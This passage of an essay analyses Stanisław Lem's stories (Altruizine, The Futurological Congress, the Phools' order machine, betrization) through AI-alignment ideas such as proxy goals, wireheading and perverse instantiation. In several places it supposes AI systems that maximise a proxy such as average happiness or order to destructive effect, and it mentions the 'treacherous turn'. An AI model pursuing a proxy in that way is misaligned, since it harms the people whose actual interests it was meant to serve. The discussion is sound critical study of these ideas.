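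A decent town would send a nurse out with him. The total pain would then be 12, almost as low as if the town expelled him alone, and lower if expelling him involved throwing stones that hurt. But the nurse would keep feeling his pain after everyone else had stopped. The drug gives nobody a reason to volunteer, so the town would need someone who already cared about him.

All these calculations assume that people pass on only their own feelings. The leaflet's wording is broad enough to include feelings received from others, in which case pain would pass back and forth and grow. In a group of 21, it would grow without limit if each person passed on just 5 percent of everything they felt to each of the others. Lem probably didn't intend this, since the villagers' agony fades as they run from the barn instead of spreading from one to the next.

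### A shortcut without an optimiser

In a perverse instantiation, a very capable AI finds the shortcut, but in "Altruizine" the townspeople look for it themselves, with ordinary human ingenuity, because they are in pain and want it to stop. The drug has no goal, and Bonhomius sincerely wants people to be kind. So anyone who changes people's incentives can cause this kind of failure without building an optimiser.

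Expelling the widow also raises the town's average happiness, so an AI that measured this average would record an improvement. The AI in the earlier Contemplators example raised the average by adding happy minds, whereas the crowd raises it by removing an unhappy one.

The discoverer's mistake was to use a copied feeling as a proxy for concern. The proxy has some basis, since people who care about a sufferer often do feel something like that person's pain. Elsewhere in the same book, a king believes that people are glad because they laugh, so he makes his subjects constantly tell each other that everything is going splendidly. He gets only the words, while altruizine reproduces an actual feeling.

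Altruizine also differs from betrization, the compulsory treatment in *Return from the Stars* that removes aggression. Altruizine leaves people as aggressive as before and gives them a new reason to attack others. *Betryzacja i etykosfera* (Kobiela, 2022) treats betrization as a literary version of Lem's idea of a "technology of ethics".

### Contagion and compassion

Psychologists call catching a feeling from someone else *emotional contagion*. A baby who cries because another baby is crying has caught its distress, probably without knowing that the other baby needs help. *Compassion* means caring that someone is suffering and wanting it to end. A person can have either without the other. Altruizine causes emotional contagion, and the discoverer assumes that compassion will follow.

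The psychologist Paul Bloom relies on this distinction in *Against Empathy* (2016). He defines empathy as feeling what someone else feels, and considers it a bad moral guide because it favours people who are close or familiar, is insensitive to the number of people affected, and can exhaust those who look after the sick. He thinks compassion can move people to help without making them share the pain. Altruizine is close to a caricature of empathy in Bloom's sense, since it makes people share the feelings only of those within fifty yards. His point about exhaustion also fits the vet, who would have been far more useful to the cow if he had wanted to help her without sharing her pain.

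Jamil Zaki, a psychologist at Stanford, takes a friendlier view of empathy in *The War for Kindness* (2019). He treats sharing a feeling, understanding it and caring about the person as related parts of empathy, and he argues that people can learn to turn their empathy up or down. If he is right, Lem's story is weak evidence against ordinary empathy, because the drug takes away this control. The vet in the story has to leave the barn to get away from the pain, whereas a nurse can step back from a patient's pain for a moment while staying at the bedside.

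In 1981 the psychologist Daniel Batson and several colleagues ran an experiment that resembles the fifty-yard rule. Volunteers watched a woman who appeared to be getting painful electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. If they refused, some would have to keep watching, while others could soon leave. When leaving was easy, most of the volunteers who had been led to see her as unlike themselves left without helping, while most of those who saw her as similar, and so presumably felt more concern for her, offered to take the shocks. The experiment was small, and critics have suggested that the helpers wanted to avoid feeling guilty afterwards. Still, giving people an easy way to leave is the right way to separate the two columns of the table.

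Altruizine is also misnamed. Los Angeles Review of Books' *Paradoxes of Altruism in the Digital Age* offers a working definition of altruism as a tendency to act against one's own interest, at some loss to oneself, when this helps others. Someone who enjoys giving money to charity can still be altruistic by this definition. But the discoverer's whole argument is that helping will be in the neighbours' own interest. If Altruizine worked perfectly, people would look after each other to relieve their own pain.

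Lem treats love in much the same way in another constructor story, discussed in Rothfork's *Cybernetics and a Humanistic Fiction* (1977). Trurl tries to cure a lovesick prince with a machine that exposes him to the charms of all the women in the universe at once. The prince goes on loving the same princess, because he is attached to a particular person and the machine can offer him only sensations.

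Lem also considered shared feeling outside the comic stories. In a passage that the quotation website Quotewise attributes to him, he writes that people's anguish disappears when they die, and calls this "a praiseworthy gift of evolution." If even a spark of that anguish could pass from one person to another, he writes, the world would be full of howling. On this view, life is bearable partly because people don't feel each other's pain, and Altruizine removes that protection.

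### Imposing happiness

The advanced beings conclude that nobody can force happiness on a society and each society has to struggle towards it on its own. This could mean that such attempts always fail, or that they are wrong even when they succeed. The objection about psychic murder is moral, since people with altered characters might be perfectly happy. The hunchback story is supposed to show that the attempts fail.

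Altruizine is odd evidence for either claim because it spreads whatever people already feel rather than producing happiness. It might have made a cheerful town more cheerful. The disaster also doesn't depend on Bonhomius having forced the drug on anyone. If everybody in town had read the leaflet and volunteered, the widow's grief would have hurt them just as much, and the way out of town would have been just as short. Their consent would have made a difference only if they could also stop taking the drug.

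The same book contains a counterexample. On the constructors' first expedition, Trurl and Klapaucius visit two kings who are preparing for war. They persuade each king to fit his soldiers with a plug in front and a socket behind, so that a whole army can join into a single mind. The kings expect perfect discipline, but companies of infantry start shouting philosophy at each other through the barracks windows, and the joined armies lose interest in fighting, as the constructors had planned. Peace is not the same as happiness, but it is a large benefit, and two outsiders successfully impose it through engineering, without asking the soldiers. Because the joined soldiers share one mind and one set of interests, they have nobody to drive away.

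Rothfork thinks *The Cyberiad* as a whole shows engineering defeating itself when it lacks humane guidance and evaluation. Bonhomius has more humane feeling than most engineers, but he neglects evaluation. He gets a clear warning at the barn and explains it away. This is easier for him than it would be for the vet, because Bonhomius felt nothing.

The story supports a narrower conclusion than the one the beings draw. An outsider who changes one thing about a society can't count on its members to respond as he would like, even if the change works as designed. This is a good reason to test changes on a small scale and take the results seriously, but it doesn't show that every attempt must fail. The beings' long record of failure would be stronger evidence of that if nobody could do better than they did, which the philosopher's proof never established.

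The beings' alternative, leaving a planet to find its own way, has no successes in the story either. On his way to the cubical planet, Klapaucius passed an ordinary planet that they were leaving alone, and its inhabitants were smashing each other to pieces.

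## Drugs and simulations: phantomatics and The Futurological Congress

The townspeople in "Altruizine" throw stones at a widow because they can't bear to feel her grief. The officials in *The Futurological Congress* instead give everyone drugs that hide misery. Lem had worked out much of the theory behind this seven years earlier in *Summa Technologiae*, where he called it *phantomatics*.

### A rose on a veranda

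Lem begins with a man sitting on a veranda, looking at a garden and smelling a rose. Engineers record the impulses in all his sensory nerves. Later they lay him in a tepid bath in a dark room and play the recording into the same nerves. He is on the veranda again, with the rose in his hand and children playing on the grass. But if he gets up and reaches for the stair railing, his hand closes on air, because the recording can't respond to anything he does.

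In phantomatics, a machine sends signals to the user's brain, picks up the signals his brain sends to his muscles, and changes the scene to match. When he turns his head, he sees the back of the room. Lem calls this a "feedback art", and he doesn't count a simulation without feedback as phantomatics. He compares that kind to a play, where someone in the audience can beg Romeo not to kill himself but can't change what happens. A phantomatics user could climb the Alps, collect a Nobel Prize from the King of Sweden, or be a shark and eat swimmers. Nobody could script all of this in advance, so the machine works from a general theme, such as Egypt under the eleventh dynasty, and a large store of facts. Lem later quoted his own pages to show that he had anticipated virtual reality, and *From Virtual Reality to Phantomatics and Back* finds the claim convincing.

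The machine controls what reaches the brain, but not how the brain responds to it. A bank clerk who orders an afternoon as Napoleon will see Napoleon's face in the mirror and his marshals around him. He will still behave like a bank clerk, and he won't speak French unless he already knew it.

### Trying to leave

A user of phantomatics, in Lem's strict sense, cannot tell when the simulation has ended. In one of Lem's examples, a customer orders a trip to the Rockies. When it is over, an assistant removes the electrodes and shows him out, and in the street he finds houses collapsing and Martians landing. The assistant and the electrodes were part of the simulation. The customer then wakes in the chair again, and a smiling technician explains that this was a higher-level program. He goes home to bed, and in the morning he discovers that an old wartime shell has destroyed his office. Old shells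 do sometimes explode, so he could be back in the real world, or he could still be in the simulation.

Lem goes through tests the customer might try. The customer could do a hundred squats, which wouldn't tire him in a vision because the machine controls his nerves but not his blood chemistry. But a better machine could make him pant by putting more carbon dioxide in the air he breathes. He could also hurry home and pull at a desk drawer that only he knows is stuck. If it slides open, that suggests he is in a vision, but his wife could then come in and say that she had a carpenter fix it that morning. He can't safely ask a friend for help either, because if the friend is part of the vision, he has told the machine what he suspects. Lem concludes that a person can be highly confident of being in the real world but never certain.

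Suppose the customer thinks it equally likely that he is at home or still in the machine. To use invented figures, his real drawer sticks 95 times in 100, since someone may have repaired it, and a simulated drawer sticks 5 times in 100 if the designers knew nothing about the real one. If the drawer sticks, he can be 95 percent sure that he is at home. But if there is one chance in five that the designers searched his house beforehand and copied the drawer, he can be only about 80 percent sure. If he knows that they copied it, pulling the drawer doesn't change the odds.

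Ring and Orseau's delusion box puts an agent in a similar position, except that the agent programs its own box, while Lem's customer depends on whoever runs the machine.

### Reaching past the senses

*Cerebromatics* is Lem's word for changing the brain itself instead of giving it false information. A cerebromatic engineer could try to give the clerk, Mr. Smith, a talent for music, or to turn him completely into Napoleon. Lem thinks the complete conversion would be murder, because a new person would replace Smith in his body, though there would be no corpse to prove the crime. Making the change gradually would have the same result, just as removing a haystack a few blades at a time still leaves no haystack. He concedes that any line between improving Smith and replacing him is arbitrary, since growing up also turns a toddler into somebody very different. The advanced beings in "Altruizine"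 make the same objection when they talk about psychic murder.

Phantomatics can have the same result, but more slowly. Lem imagines a man who believes people are good but is made to witness wickedness for years, in visions or staged events. He may give up the belief, even though nobody has touched his brain. A baby raised in a vision of cave life would become a savage.

*Summa* also discusses pleasure centres, under "central phantomatics". Lem describes Olds and Milner's rats and mentions evidence that stimulating the human brain can produce pleasant sensations or fear, depending on where it is stimulated. He compares the practice to masturbation and won't call it art, but he doesn't think moral outrage will prevent it, since people already take alcohol and other poisons to feel good. This is human wireheading, and Lem may have described it five years before Niven's novella. However, Hryniewicz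 (2025), in *Stanisława Lema archeologia przyszłości. Przypadek Kongresu futurologicznego*, mentions in passing that Lem went on expanding *Summa* for years, so the passage could be a later addition.

Within a few lines of discussing the rats, Lem reports that the cyberneticist Stafford Beer and others wanted to build reward and punishment into very complex self-regulating machines. He doesn't go on to ask whether such a machine might learn to trigger its own reward, as the rats did with the pedal.

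Finally, Lem imagines a planet whose people have all connected themselves for life to a "Superphantomat", while automatic devices feed them through the blood. This arrangement would last one generation. Lem calls it "a kind of pleasant suicide of a civilization" and concludes that it can't happen. That doesn't follow, because people sometimes adopt arrangements that destroy them, as he comes close to admitting in *The Futurological Congress*.

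### The congress

Ijon Tichy attends the Eighth World Futurological Congress, on overpopulation, at a Hilton in Costa Rica. The management guarantees that there are no bombs in the rooms and supplies each room with a coil of mountain rope, a packet of biscuits and a metal bar. There are so many papers that speakers call out only their paragraph numbers. An American delegate shocks the hall by repeating that everything leads to 22, the number for final catastrophe.

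During the night Tichy drinks from the tap. The government expects trouble and has put *benignimizers*, drugs that make people helplessly kind, in the water. When rioting breaks out, it sends planes to bombard the city with more such drugs. The Paris Review lists substances called Felicitine and Placidol, and "Love Thy Neighbor" bombs. Tichy recognizes the danger because of his early dose and shelters in the sewer under the hotel, but he still breathes in a nearly lethal amount.

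A series of false rescues follows. Tichy escapes by jetpack, then falls into the sewer water and finds that he never left. A helicopter takes him away and crashes, and he wakes in hospital to learn that surgeons have put his brain into a young woman's body. Later he has the body of a fat, red-haired man, until he hits the water again. When soldiers arrive once more, he assumes this rescue is also false and refuses to move. Counter-revolutionaries then find and shoot him. The doctors who treat him can't cure his confusion, so they freeze him until medicine improves, and he wakes in 2039.

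### Life by prescription

The world of 2039 seems delightful. Anyone can borrow any sum from the bank without interest, and the bank doesn't chase debtors, because most people take a drug that makes them too proud and conscientious to default. People take other drugs, such as sympathine for a friendly talk and recriminol for a quarrel. They buy books at a "psychedeli" and eat them instead of reading them. The language has changed to match, as Majcher (2025) shows in *Neologizm autorski oraz jego przekład*, a study of how Michael Kandel translated the novel's invented words. In the Polish, when Tichy says that something means nothing, a professor corrects him with a verb that blends meaning with tasting. In Kandel's version, "I don't follow" becomes "I don't swallow".

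At a party, someone slips a drug called gospel-credendium into Tichy's tea, and he preaches a sermon praising his napkin and kneels to a teacup. He considers this an idiotic joke. His relationship with Aileen, a nurse, upsets him more. After they quarrel, she holds out two pills and asks him to choose which one she should take. Culture.pl explains that Tichy is disgusted that she can't make up her mind about the two of them without chemicals, and he leaves her.

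He also gets to know George Symington, who works for Procrustics Inc. The company sells visions in which customers can abuse people they dislike, and Symington is proud of making the torturer feel that he serves some higher purpose. Lem had argued both for and against such visions in *Summa*. Nobody is to blame for his dreams, so a man who murders his enemy in a phantomat might do no harm and lose the urge to kill. But people want the real thing, as art lovers want a real van Gogh and not a perfect copy, so the vision might only be practice for a real murder. A built-in censor that stopped all violence would also stop Hamlet from stabbing Polonius.

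Everybody wheezes, which spoils the idyll. Tichy's old colleague Professor Trottelreiner explains the wheezing over a meal in an expensive restaurant. He says the mood drugs are trifles compared with *mascons*, which hide a real object behind a false image so well that the user can't tell which of his perceptions are false. When Tichy sniffs an antidote the professor gives him, called up'n'at'm, the restaurant turns into a concrete bunker and the stuffed pheasant turns into grey-brown gruel.

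With stronger doses, Tichy finds that people who think they are driving are running through the streets, and people who think they are in a lift are climbing the empty shaft. Robots whip them along. A further dose shows him that these robots are human beings who believe they are machines, and that other people are asleep under the snow. The wheezing reverses the squat test from *Summa*, in which a man who isn't tired after a hundred squats can tell that the exercise was unreal. In the novel, people who are exhausted after sitting in a car could infer that the car is unreal, but hardly anyone does.

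Tichy reaches the top of a skyscraper and finds Symington in a modest office. Symington explains that the year is really 2098, that the glaciers are coming, and that he and a few others stay awake to manage the illusion. The two men fight and fall out of the window. Tichy lands in the sewer under the Hilton, on the second day of the congress, and laughs with relief.

The whole future was a hallucination, including the parts that the antidote, up'n'at'm, revealed. Tichy had trusted the antidote because everything looked worse after he took it, but the gruel was no more real than the pheasant. He has returned to the sewer several times before, and by Lem's argument in *Summa*, he can't be certain that it is real either.

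### Mood, perception and desire

SF Encyclopedia's *Lem, Stanisław* treats the novel as a development of phantomatics. That description fits the mascons, but many of the other drugs do something different. They fall into three groups, according to whether they change a person's mood, perception or desires. By perception I mean what a person believes to be true, whether through the senses or not.

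Suppose a family lives in a flat that is 8 degrees inside. If a drug changes their mood, they know that the flat is cold but feel cheerful anyway. If it changes their perception, they think the flat is warm. If it changes their desires, they know that the flat is cold and want it that way. In each case, they will tell a caller that they are content. But if the caller asks whether the heating works, the cheerful family will say no, the deceived family will say yes, and the family with new desires will say no and ask him not to repair it.

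The earlier formula, score = *g*(*v*(*p*(*s*))), puts mood and desire together under valuation, *v*. Lem's devices are a good reason to separate them.

| Device | Main change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Felicitine and Placidol | Mood | Rioters feel happy and calm |
| Electrodes in the pleasure centres | Mood | The user feels pleasure, whatever is going on |
| Sympathine and recriminol | Mood | People feel friendly or quarrelsome |
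| The phantomat | Perception | The user sees and feels a false world |
| Mascons | Perception | False images cover real objects |
| Procrustics' visions | Perception | Customers believe they are hurting someone |
| Benignimizers and "Love Thy Neighbor" bombs | Desire | People want to be kind to their enemies |
| Gospel-credendium | Desire | Tichy wants to worship a napkin |
| The borrowers' drug | Desire | Debtors want to repay |
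| Cerebromatics | Desire | The engineer changes what Smith cares about, and perhaps who he is |

Some of these placements are debatable. Benignimizers presumably feel pleasant as well, and cerebromatics could change almost anything. Under gospel-credendium, Tichy still sees an ordinary napkin and only his attitude to it changes, though the drug at first seems to act on beliefs. Mascons are hard to place because they act inside the brain, as cerebromatics does, but have the same effect as a phantomat. They also leave people in a shared world, where people bump into one another and eat real gruel, so the civilisation can last longer than it could with Lem's Superphantomat.

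Changing people's desires is the hardest of the three for those people to object to. Hryniewicz quotes the planner in B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, who boasts that the people he controls do what they want to do and therefore never revolt.

### Symington's defence

Human officials run the deception. They don't have enough food, space and warmth for everybody, so they manage the shortage with drugs. Nobody in the novel has told an AI to make people happy, and even the police robots turn out to be people.

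Symington sees himself as an anaesthetist. "We keep this civilisation narcotised, for otherwise it could not endure itself," he tells Tichy, in the English text that Culture.pl quotes. In the Polish dialogue that Hryniewicz reproduces, he adds that a civilisation that must die should at least not suffer, and that hiding a truth nobody can change is the last humane duty. His argument comes to this:

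1. People who knew the truth about their world would suffer unbearably.
2. Nobody can do anything to improve that world.
3. The drugs prevent the suffering without doing serious harm.
4. Anyone who can spare people pointless suffering should do it, even by deceiving them.

Symington's own case counts against the claim that people can't bear the truth, since he knows it and still goes to the office. He says only that those who stay awake have the harder lot. Tichy has seen the snow and the rubbish too, and is surprised by his disgust and fear at the thought of returning to the illusion. He feels as if he would rather freeze on a rubbish heap, knowing where he is, than owe his comfort to visions. Lem told Kandel in a 1974 letter that he is speaking through the narrator in these last pages. He was explaining a change of style, but the remark suggests that he shared Tichy's feeling. Symington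 and Tichy don't show that everyone could bear the truth, and many people probably couldn't.

Even if nobody can stop the glaciers, it doesn't follow that nothing can improve the world. People might still be able to bring the sleepers in from the snow, distribute the gruel more fairly or have fewer children. Kukulak compares the drugs to a narcotic for a dying patient, but a dying patient should also get basic care, such as blankets.

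Tichy also can't check the diagnosis. Trottelreiner knows about the mascons and still thinks the world has a little over twenty billion people. Symington says there are 69 billion registered and about 26 billion in hiding. If a professor who knows about the mascons can be wrong by a factor of four, Tichy has little reason to believe the next set of figures.

The drugs clearly harm people. Someone who thinks he is driving will run until he collapses, and someone who can't see the snow won't get out of it. Pain and cold are unpleasant, but they prompt people to protect themselves. An anaesthetist can suppress pain more safely because he keeps the patient still and watches his breathing, while Symington's patients are moving about in traffic.

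Tichy attacks the duty to deceive. He asks why Symington wants to convince him when he will forget the conversation anyway. He says Symington wouldn't need arguments if the drugs were as good as he claims, so Symington must know that a chemical victory is a fraud. The objection is strong because Symington evidently wants the agreement of someone who can still refuse. It doesn't prove that the deception is wrong, since a doctor may also want a colleague's approval for treatment the patient can't understand. But Symington's response damages his case more than anything Tichy says. He loses his temper, shouts that he has chemical hells as well as paradises, and reaches for a button.

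### Why nobody complains

In *Dialogues*, Lem had blamed the breakdown of societies on blocked information. Mascons block it by altering what people perceive. Symington doesn't need to censor people's accounts of what they see, because they sincerely report that all is well.

Suppose a city has 1,000 heated buildings, and the heating fails in 5 percent of the working ones every year. Officials repair whatever the residents complain about. Then they start hiding the cold with mascons. The complaints stop, so the repairs stop too. After 14 years more than half the buildings are cold, but neither complaints nor a happiness survey would show officials any difference from a city where all the heating worked.

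Telling people the truth in the first year would have meant admitting to 50 cold buildings, and residents would have insisted on repairs. After 14 years, it means telling hundreds of thousands of people that they have been freezing for most of their children's lives. Symington may be right that it is now too late to wake anyone, but the case for keeping quiet has grown this strong only because he and his colleagues kept quiet before.

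Drugs that only improve people's mood would do less damage of this kind. The cheerful family in the cold flat can still report that the heating has failed, though they may not bother. With mascons, only the few officials who stay awake know about the cold, and nobody else can tell if they are incompetent or lying.

### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, which also introduced the utility monster, Nozick asked whether people would plug themselves into a machine that gave them any experiences they liked. They would float in a tank with electrodes in their brains, believing that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years they would come out briefly to choose their experiences for the next two. Nozick expected most readers to refuse. He argued that people want to do things, not merely feel as if they were doing them, and that they want to be a certain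 kind of person, which someone floating in a tank is not. They also want contact with a reality that other people haven't made up. He called plugging in "a kind of suicide", much as Lem had.

Lem always takes into account the problem of who would service the machines if everyone plugged in, which Nozick told his readers to ignore. This problem is why the Superphantomat lasts only one generation and why Symington's job exists.

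In a survey that the philosopher Dan Weijers published in 2014, 84 percent of respondents turned down Nozick's experience machine, though often not for his reasons. Some found the machine frightening, for example, or thought of their responsibilities to others.

The *status quo objection* offers another explanation. People may refuse the machine because they tend to prefer whatever they already have, and not because they care about reality. Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter if It's Real?* (2010) by asking students to imagine learning that they were already in the machine by mistake and could stay or leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46 percent chose to stay. Half stayed when told that they were really millionaire artists in Monaco, and 87 percent stayed when told that they were really in a maximum-security prison.

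The results suggest that most people give reality some weight, but not enough to exchange a pleasant life for a prison cell. Hardly any would have stayed if they cared only about reality, while the 54 percent who chose to leave a tolerable life for an unknown one would have had no reason to do so if they cared only about how life feels. These are small surveys of what people say about an imaginary choice, so the exact percentages don't matter much.

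De Brigard's question is very close to Tichy's situation, and the responses to the prison version support Symington. Most people might well choose the mascons over the ice. But 13 percent of respondents chose prison, and the same share of Symington's 95 billion people would be more than 12 billion.

People's willingness to accept artificial happiness also depends on how it is delivered. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that only about three people in ten would plug into the machine, while slightly more than half would take a pill with a similar effect. Nearly nine in ten would take a pill that helped them function better in real life. A society that would never agree to live in tanks might therefore gradually accept Lem's drugs.

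### When nobody is asked

Nozick's customers know about the machine before they enter it, choose their experiences, and get regular chances to stop. Symington's subjects have no such knowledge, choice or chance to stop. Someone who would accept Nozick's offer can still object to what Symington does, just as someone who wants an operation can object to a stranger performing it on him in his sleep.

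A hedonist might reply that a lack of permission matters only if it makes people feel worse, and that people who never find out feel fine. On that view, Symington's only faults are practical, such as the running and the snow. Anyone who thinks people have a claim to decide about their own lives will say he wrongs even those who would have agreed. He has also chosen the wrong life for the 12 billion who would have refused.

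Asking them now is difficult, because a drugged person who says he is content doesn't know what the question is about, and Symington could make him say it anyway. To get a meaningful answer, the officials would have to wake people up and tell them about the ice, which would cause the suffering they want to prevent. They could have asked people before things became hopeless whether they would want to know, as doctors ask patients about end-of-life treatment. Those who wanted the mascons could then have had them, and the others could have stayed undrugged and worked on the heating.

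Hryniewicz relates the novel to another part of Nozick's book, the attack on utopias designed in advance and in full detail. Nozick argues that a perfect society can never change. If a change is for the better, the society wasn't perfect before, and if it is for the worse, the society was imperfect because it allowed the change. Hryniewicz connects this argument with the novel's circular plot, which returns Tichy to the congress with every problem unsolved.

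The argument fits the people's illusion better than it fits Symington's plan. He claims only to be making a dying society comfortable, not to have built a perfect one, and the ice keeps advancing while the illusion hides it. But Nozick also complains that the inhabitants of such utopias can't choose new arrangements. That applies to Symington's subjects, who can't choose to leave an illusion they don't know they are in.

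## Governing by machine and by design: the Phools, betrization and the ethicsphere

Symington's drugs at least keep people comfortable. Lem also wrote about reformers who want people to be orderly, or unable to hurt one another, rather than happy. A machine that pursues order can go wrong in much the same way as one that pursues smiles, and people may hate living in perfect safety, even though these goals look easier to specify than happiness. People disagree about what happiness is, but anyone can count assaults or see whether things are in their places.

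### The Rainbow Palace

In the Twenty-Fourth Voyage, Tichy lands among a people called the Phools in English and *Indioci* in Polish, one letter away from *idioci* ("idiots"). Worn out by mass unemployment and other economic troubles, they put a machine in charge. According to the publisher's description on Bookmate, the assembly that appoints it is called the Plenum Moronicum.

The machine's full name is the Voluntary Universaliser of Absolute Order, and its Polish initials spell a vulgar word for the buttocks. *Nie być Indiotą. O „Dziennikach gwiazdowych” Stanisława Lema* (Wołk, 2017) quotes some of the passages about its work. The machine stockpiles marble, granite, rock crystal, copper, gold and silver. Then it rattles and smokes dreadfully as it builds the Rainbow Palace, the grandest building any Phool has seen. It turns the Phools into identical, lifeless discs and lays them out across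 the planet in attractive patterns.

Anyone can have someone else taken to the palace, even though the word "Voluntary" suggests some limit on force. If a Phool wants his brother or his neighbour to rise to the state of "Circular Order", he calls the black automata, which appear at once and take away whomever he names.

This loophole makes the limit nearly useless. Suppose a Phool who would never volunteer has 50 acquaintances, and each has a 2 percent chance of wanting to be rid of him in a given year. If they decide independently, his chance of getting through the year is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. If the machine took only volunteers, he would be safe. Denunciation alone can't empty the planet, because nobody remains to name the last Phool, so he has to walk in on his own.

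### Checking the five premises

The argument about perverse instantiation starts with order as a proxy for what the Phools wanted, an end to their troubles. Order is a reasonable sign that a society has overcome them, but it is a poor thing to maximise, because even a Phool getting up to fetch a glass of water disturbs it. Jarzębski (2006) remarks in *Modele ewolucji u Lema* that Absolute Order in this story rejects all life as an unavoidable mess.

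The machine is plainly competent, and the discs suit its objective very well. Living Phools would need food and jobs, and the machine would have to put them back whenever they wandered off. Discs stay where it lays them and need no jobs, so unemployment disappears too.

The fourth premise, that nothing in the objective counts against the extreme action, fits less well. If the machine may act only on request, it has a rule about method, like one programmers might add to stop an AI from doing things to people without their consent. The machine never has to break this rule or trick anybody, because the Phools send each other in.

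The fifth premise, that nobody can notice the problem and correct it in time, seems to be false on this planet. The machine works in a magnificent building and leaves the results in the open. The Phools could see what was happening to their neighbours, but they kept calling the automata.

The Phools' cooperation doesn't make the result a success by Bostrom's test, which is what people intended when they set the goal. They presumably hoped to live in an orderly society, not to become decorations on the ground. But the machine doesn't need a "treacherous turn", because it has no reason to hide its plans from people who won't object to them.

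Lem's first readers had reason to recognise this behaviour. The story appeared in a literary weekly around the end of 1953, within a year of Stalin's death. Wołk finds allusions in it to communist propaganda about a "new man" and a perfect order, to the practice of informing on neighbours, and to the Palace of Culture and Science, then under construction in Warsaw. Three censors read the book version and raised no objections. They saw it almost entirely as criticism of capitalism, especially American capitalism, and classed it as reading for young people.

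If Wołk is right, the Phools' cooperation is weak evidence that they consent. Under a reign of terror, someone who keeps quiet or reports a neighbour may be afraid of going first.

### A machine that does Nothing

In Lem's story "How the World Was Saved", the constructor Trurl builds a machine that can make anything whose name begins with *n*. It makes needles and noodles but refuses to make natrium, because that is only sodium, which begins with *s*. Klapaucius, annoyed by Trurl's boasting, asks to test it. He orders Nature and gets a crowd of quarrelling naturalists, orders Negative and gets a small world of antimatter, and then tells the machine to do Nothing.

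The machine sits still. Klapaucius claims victory because he asked for active, aggressive Nothingness, not idleness. Trurl shouts that Klapaucius is confusing the machine, but it has understood and begins to remove things from the world.

At first this looks like an improvement, because nonsense, nausea and nepotism are among the first things to go. Klapaucius isn't worried, because he thinks only things beginning with *n* can vanish. The machine explains that it can create only things beginning with *n*, but Nothingness is one of them, so it can abolish whatever it likes. When the gruncheons and the pritons start to disappear, Klapaucius screams at it to stop. It does, though a few more things vanish first. It offers to bring back nausea and narrow-mindedness, but it can't restore his beloved zits, which begin with *z*. This is the story's explanation for why readers have never heard of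 zits in this sense.

The most literal reading of the order was to sit still, which was harmless. The trouble started when Klapaucius argued the machine out of that reading, so this is not a simple case of literal obedience, though it looks like one. In Bostrom's examples, programmers want something sensible and describe it badly, whereas Klapaucius precisely describes something he doesn't want, because he is trying to embarrass his friend. Understanding language better would not have been enough to save the zits, because the machine would also have had to understand his motive and care about it.

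The machine's vanity gives Klapaucius time to change his mind. It explains that if it had made Nothing all at once, nobody would have been left to confirm that it had carried out the order, so it works gradually.

Krzanowski and Polak (2021), in *The Future of AI*, draw three warnings from the story: (1) innocent-looking technologies can have great destructive power, (2) people may find them almost impossible to stop and the damage impossible to repair, and (3) engineers can't foresee everything a general-purpose machine will do. The first and third fit well, since Trurl evidently has no idea what his machine can do with one particular word. The second is only half right. The machine stops when Klapaucius tells it to, but the damage is permanent because it can destroy things whose names begin with any letter and restore only those that begin with one.

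### Betrization

In *Return from the Stars*, people alter their children instead of handing power to a machine. The astronaut Hal Bregg returns from an expedition that lasted ten years for him and 127 on Earth. While he was away, betrization became universal and compulsory. The name comes from the three scientists behind the theory, Bennet, Trimaldi and Zakharov, though Kobiela also hears the English word "better" in it. The treatment acts on the developing forebrain through enzymes that break down proteins, and the effect lasts for life.

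Bregg looks up the results. Treated people have aggressive drives that are 80 to 88 percent weaker, and they stop associating aggression with pleasant feelings. Only 18 percent can carry out a pretend murder, for instance on a dummy, and only once they are completely certain that it is lifeless. Treated people's willingness to risk their own lives falls by 87 percent on average.

According to Bregg's reading, a treated man doesn't kill because killing can't enter his head. Kobiela takes this to mean that the thought of killing no longer motivates him to act. A man who couldn't even imagine a murder would have lost part of his understanding, but the treatment doesn't affect intelligence or personality.

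People seem to Bregg to have lost their curiosity, their deep feelings and any culture worth having, and he thinks the treatment has taken away their freedom. The novel calls the removal of the killer in man a "mutilation". In one scene Bregg and Olaf, another returned astronaut, are enjoying a boxing match when Bregg notices a woman at a ground-floor window, white with shock because she has never seen people hit each other. He freezes, and Olaf knocks him to his knees.

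The best argument for betrization is the number of lives it would save. If a planet had 100,000 killings a year and they fell only in proportion to aggressive drives, betrization would save at least 80,000 lives a year, and it would also prevent wars. Bregg would have to argue that the quality of the theatre matters more than those lives. Kobiela thinks that, judged apart from the novel, the arguments for the treatment seem to balance its faults. He cites a chapter by the critic Peter Swirski, "Betrization Is the Worst Solution… Except for All Others", and an article by Szutta that connects the novel with the debate about human enhancement.

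Kobiela criticizes Lem's thought experiment for making one treatment remove both aggression and the willingness to take risks, when nothing shows that the two have to go together. Much of the novel's case against betrization, such as the end of dangerous exploration, seems to come from the loss of risk-taking. A treatment that removed only aggression might have prevented murder without ending exploration. The people in the novel have also learned to control gravity, so readers can't tell how much of their dullness is due to betrization.

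The lost courage resembles the side effects in the AI examples, but people in the novel know about it. Somebody has measured the fall in risk-taking to the nearest percent, and society keeps the treatment anyway, perhaps because it counts the caution as a benefit. Betrization is therefore a bad trade-off at worst, rather than a perverse instantiation.

Nobody treated in childhood can properly judge this bargain, because the treatment has shaped how they feel about danger and violence. Bregg can judge it from outside, but he has spent his life on the kind of adventure that betrization discourages.

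Stopping would also be dangerous. If one generation left its children untreated, those children would grow up among adults far less able to fight back.

### A sleeve like a tin pipe

In *Observation on the Spot* Lem tried changing people's surroundings rather than the people themselves. Tichy travels to the planet Encja, whose intelligent birds are divided into two hostile states, Kurdlandia and Luzania. Luzania has filled its environment with *bystry* (roughly "quick ones"), molecule-sized logical devices that together form the ethicsphere.

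Xirax, a philosopher of Encja, gives a reason for wanting an ethicsphere. He teaches that the world is unjust to living beings because it is easier to destroy than to create, easier to torment than to make happy, and easier to kill than to bring to life. Trurl's machine was built on the same imbalance. Jarzębski reports that Lem told him several times he agreed with Xirax, but Kobiela quotes an interview in which Lem distances himself somewhat from Xirax.

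The Luzanians want their surroundings to enforce ethics as nature enforces physics. People could still want to hit someone, but doing so would be as impossible as walking through a wall.

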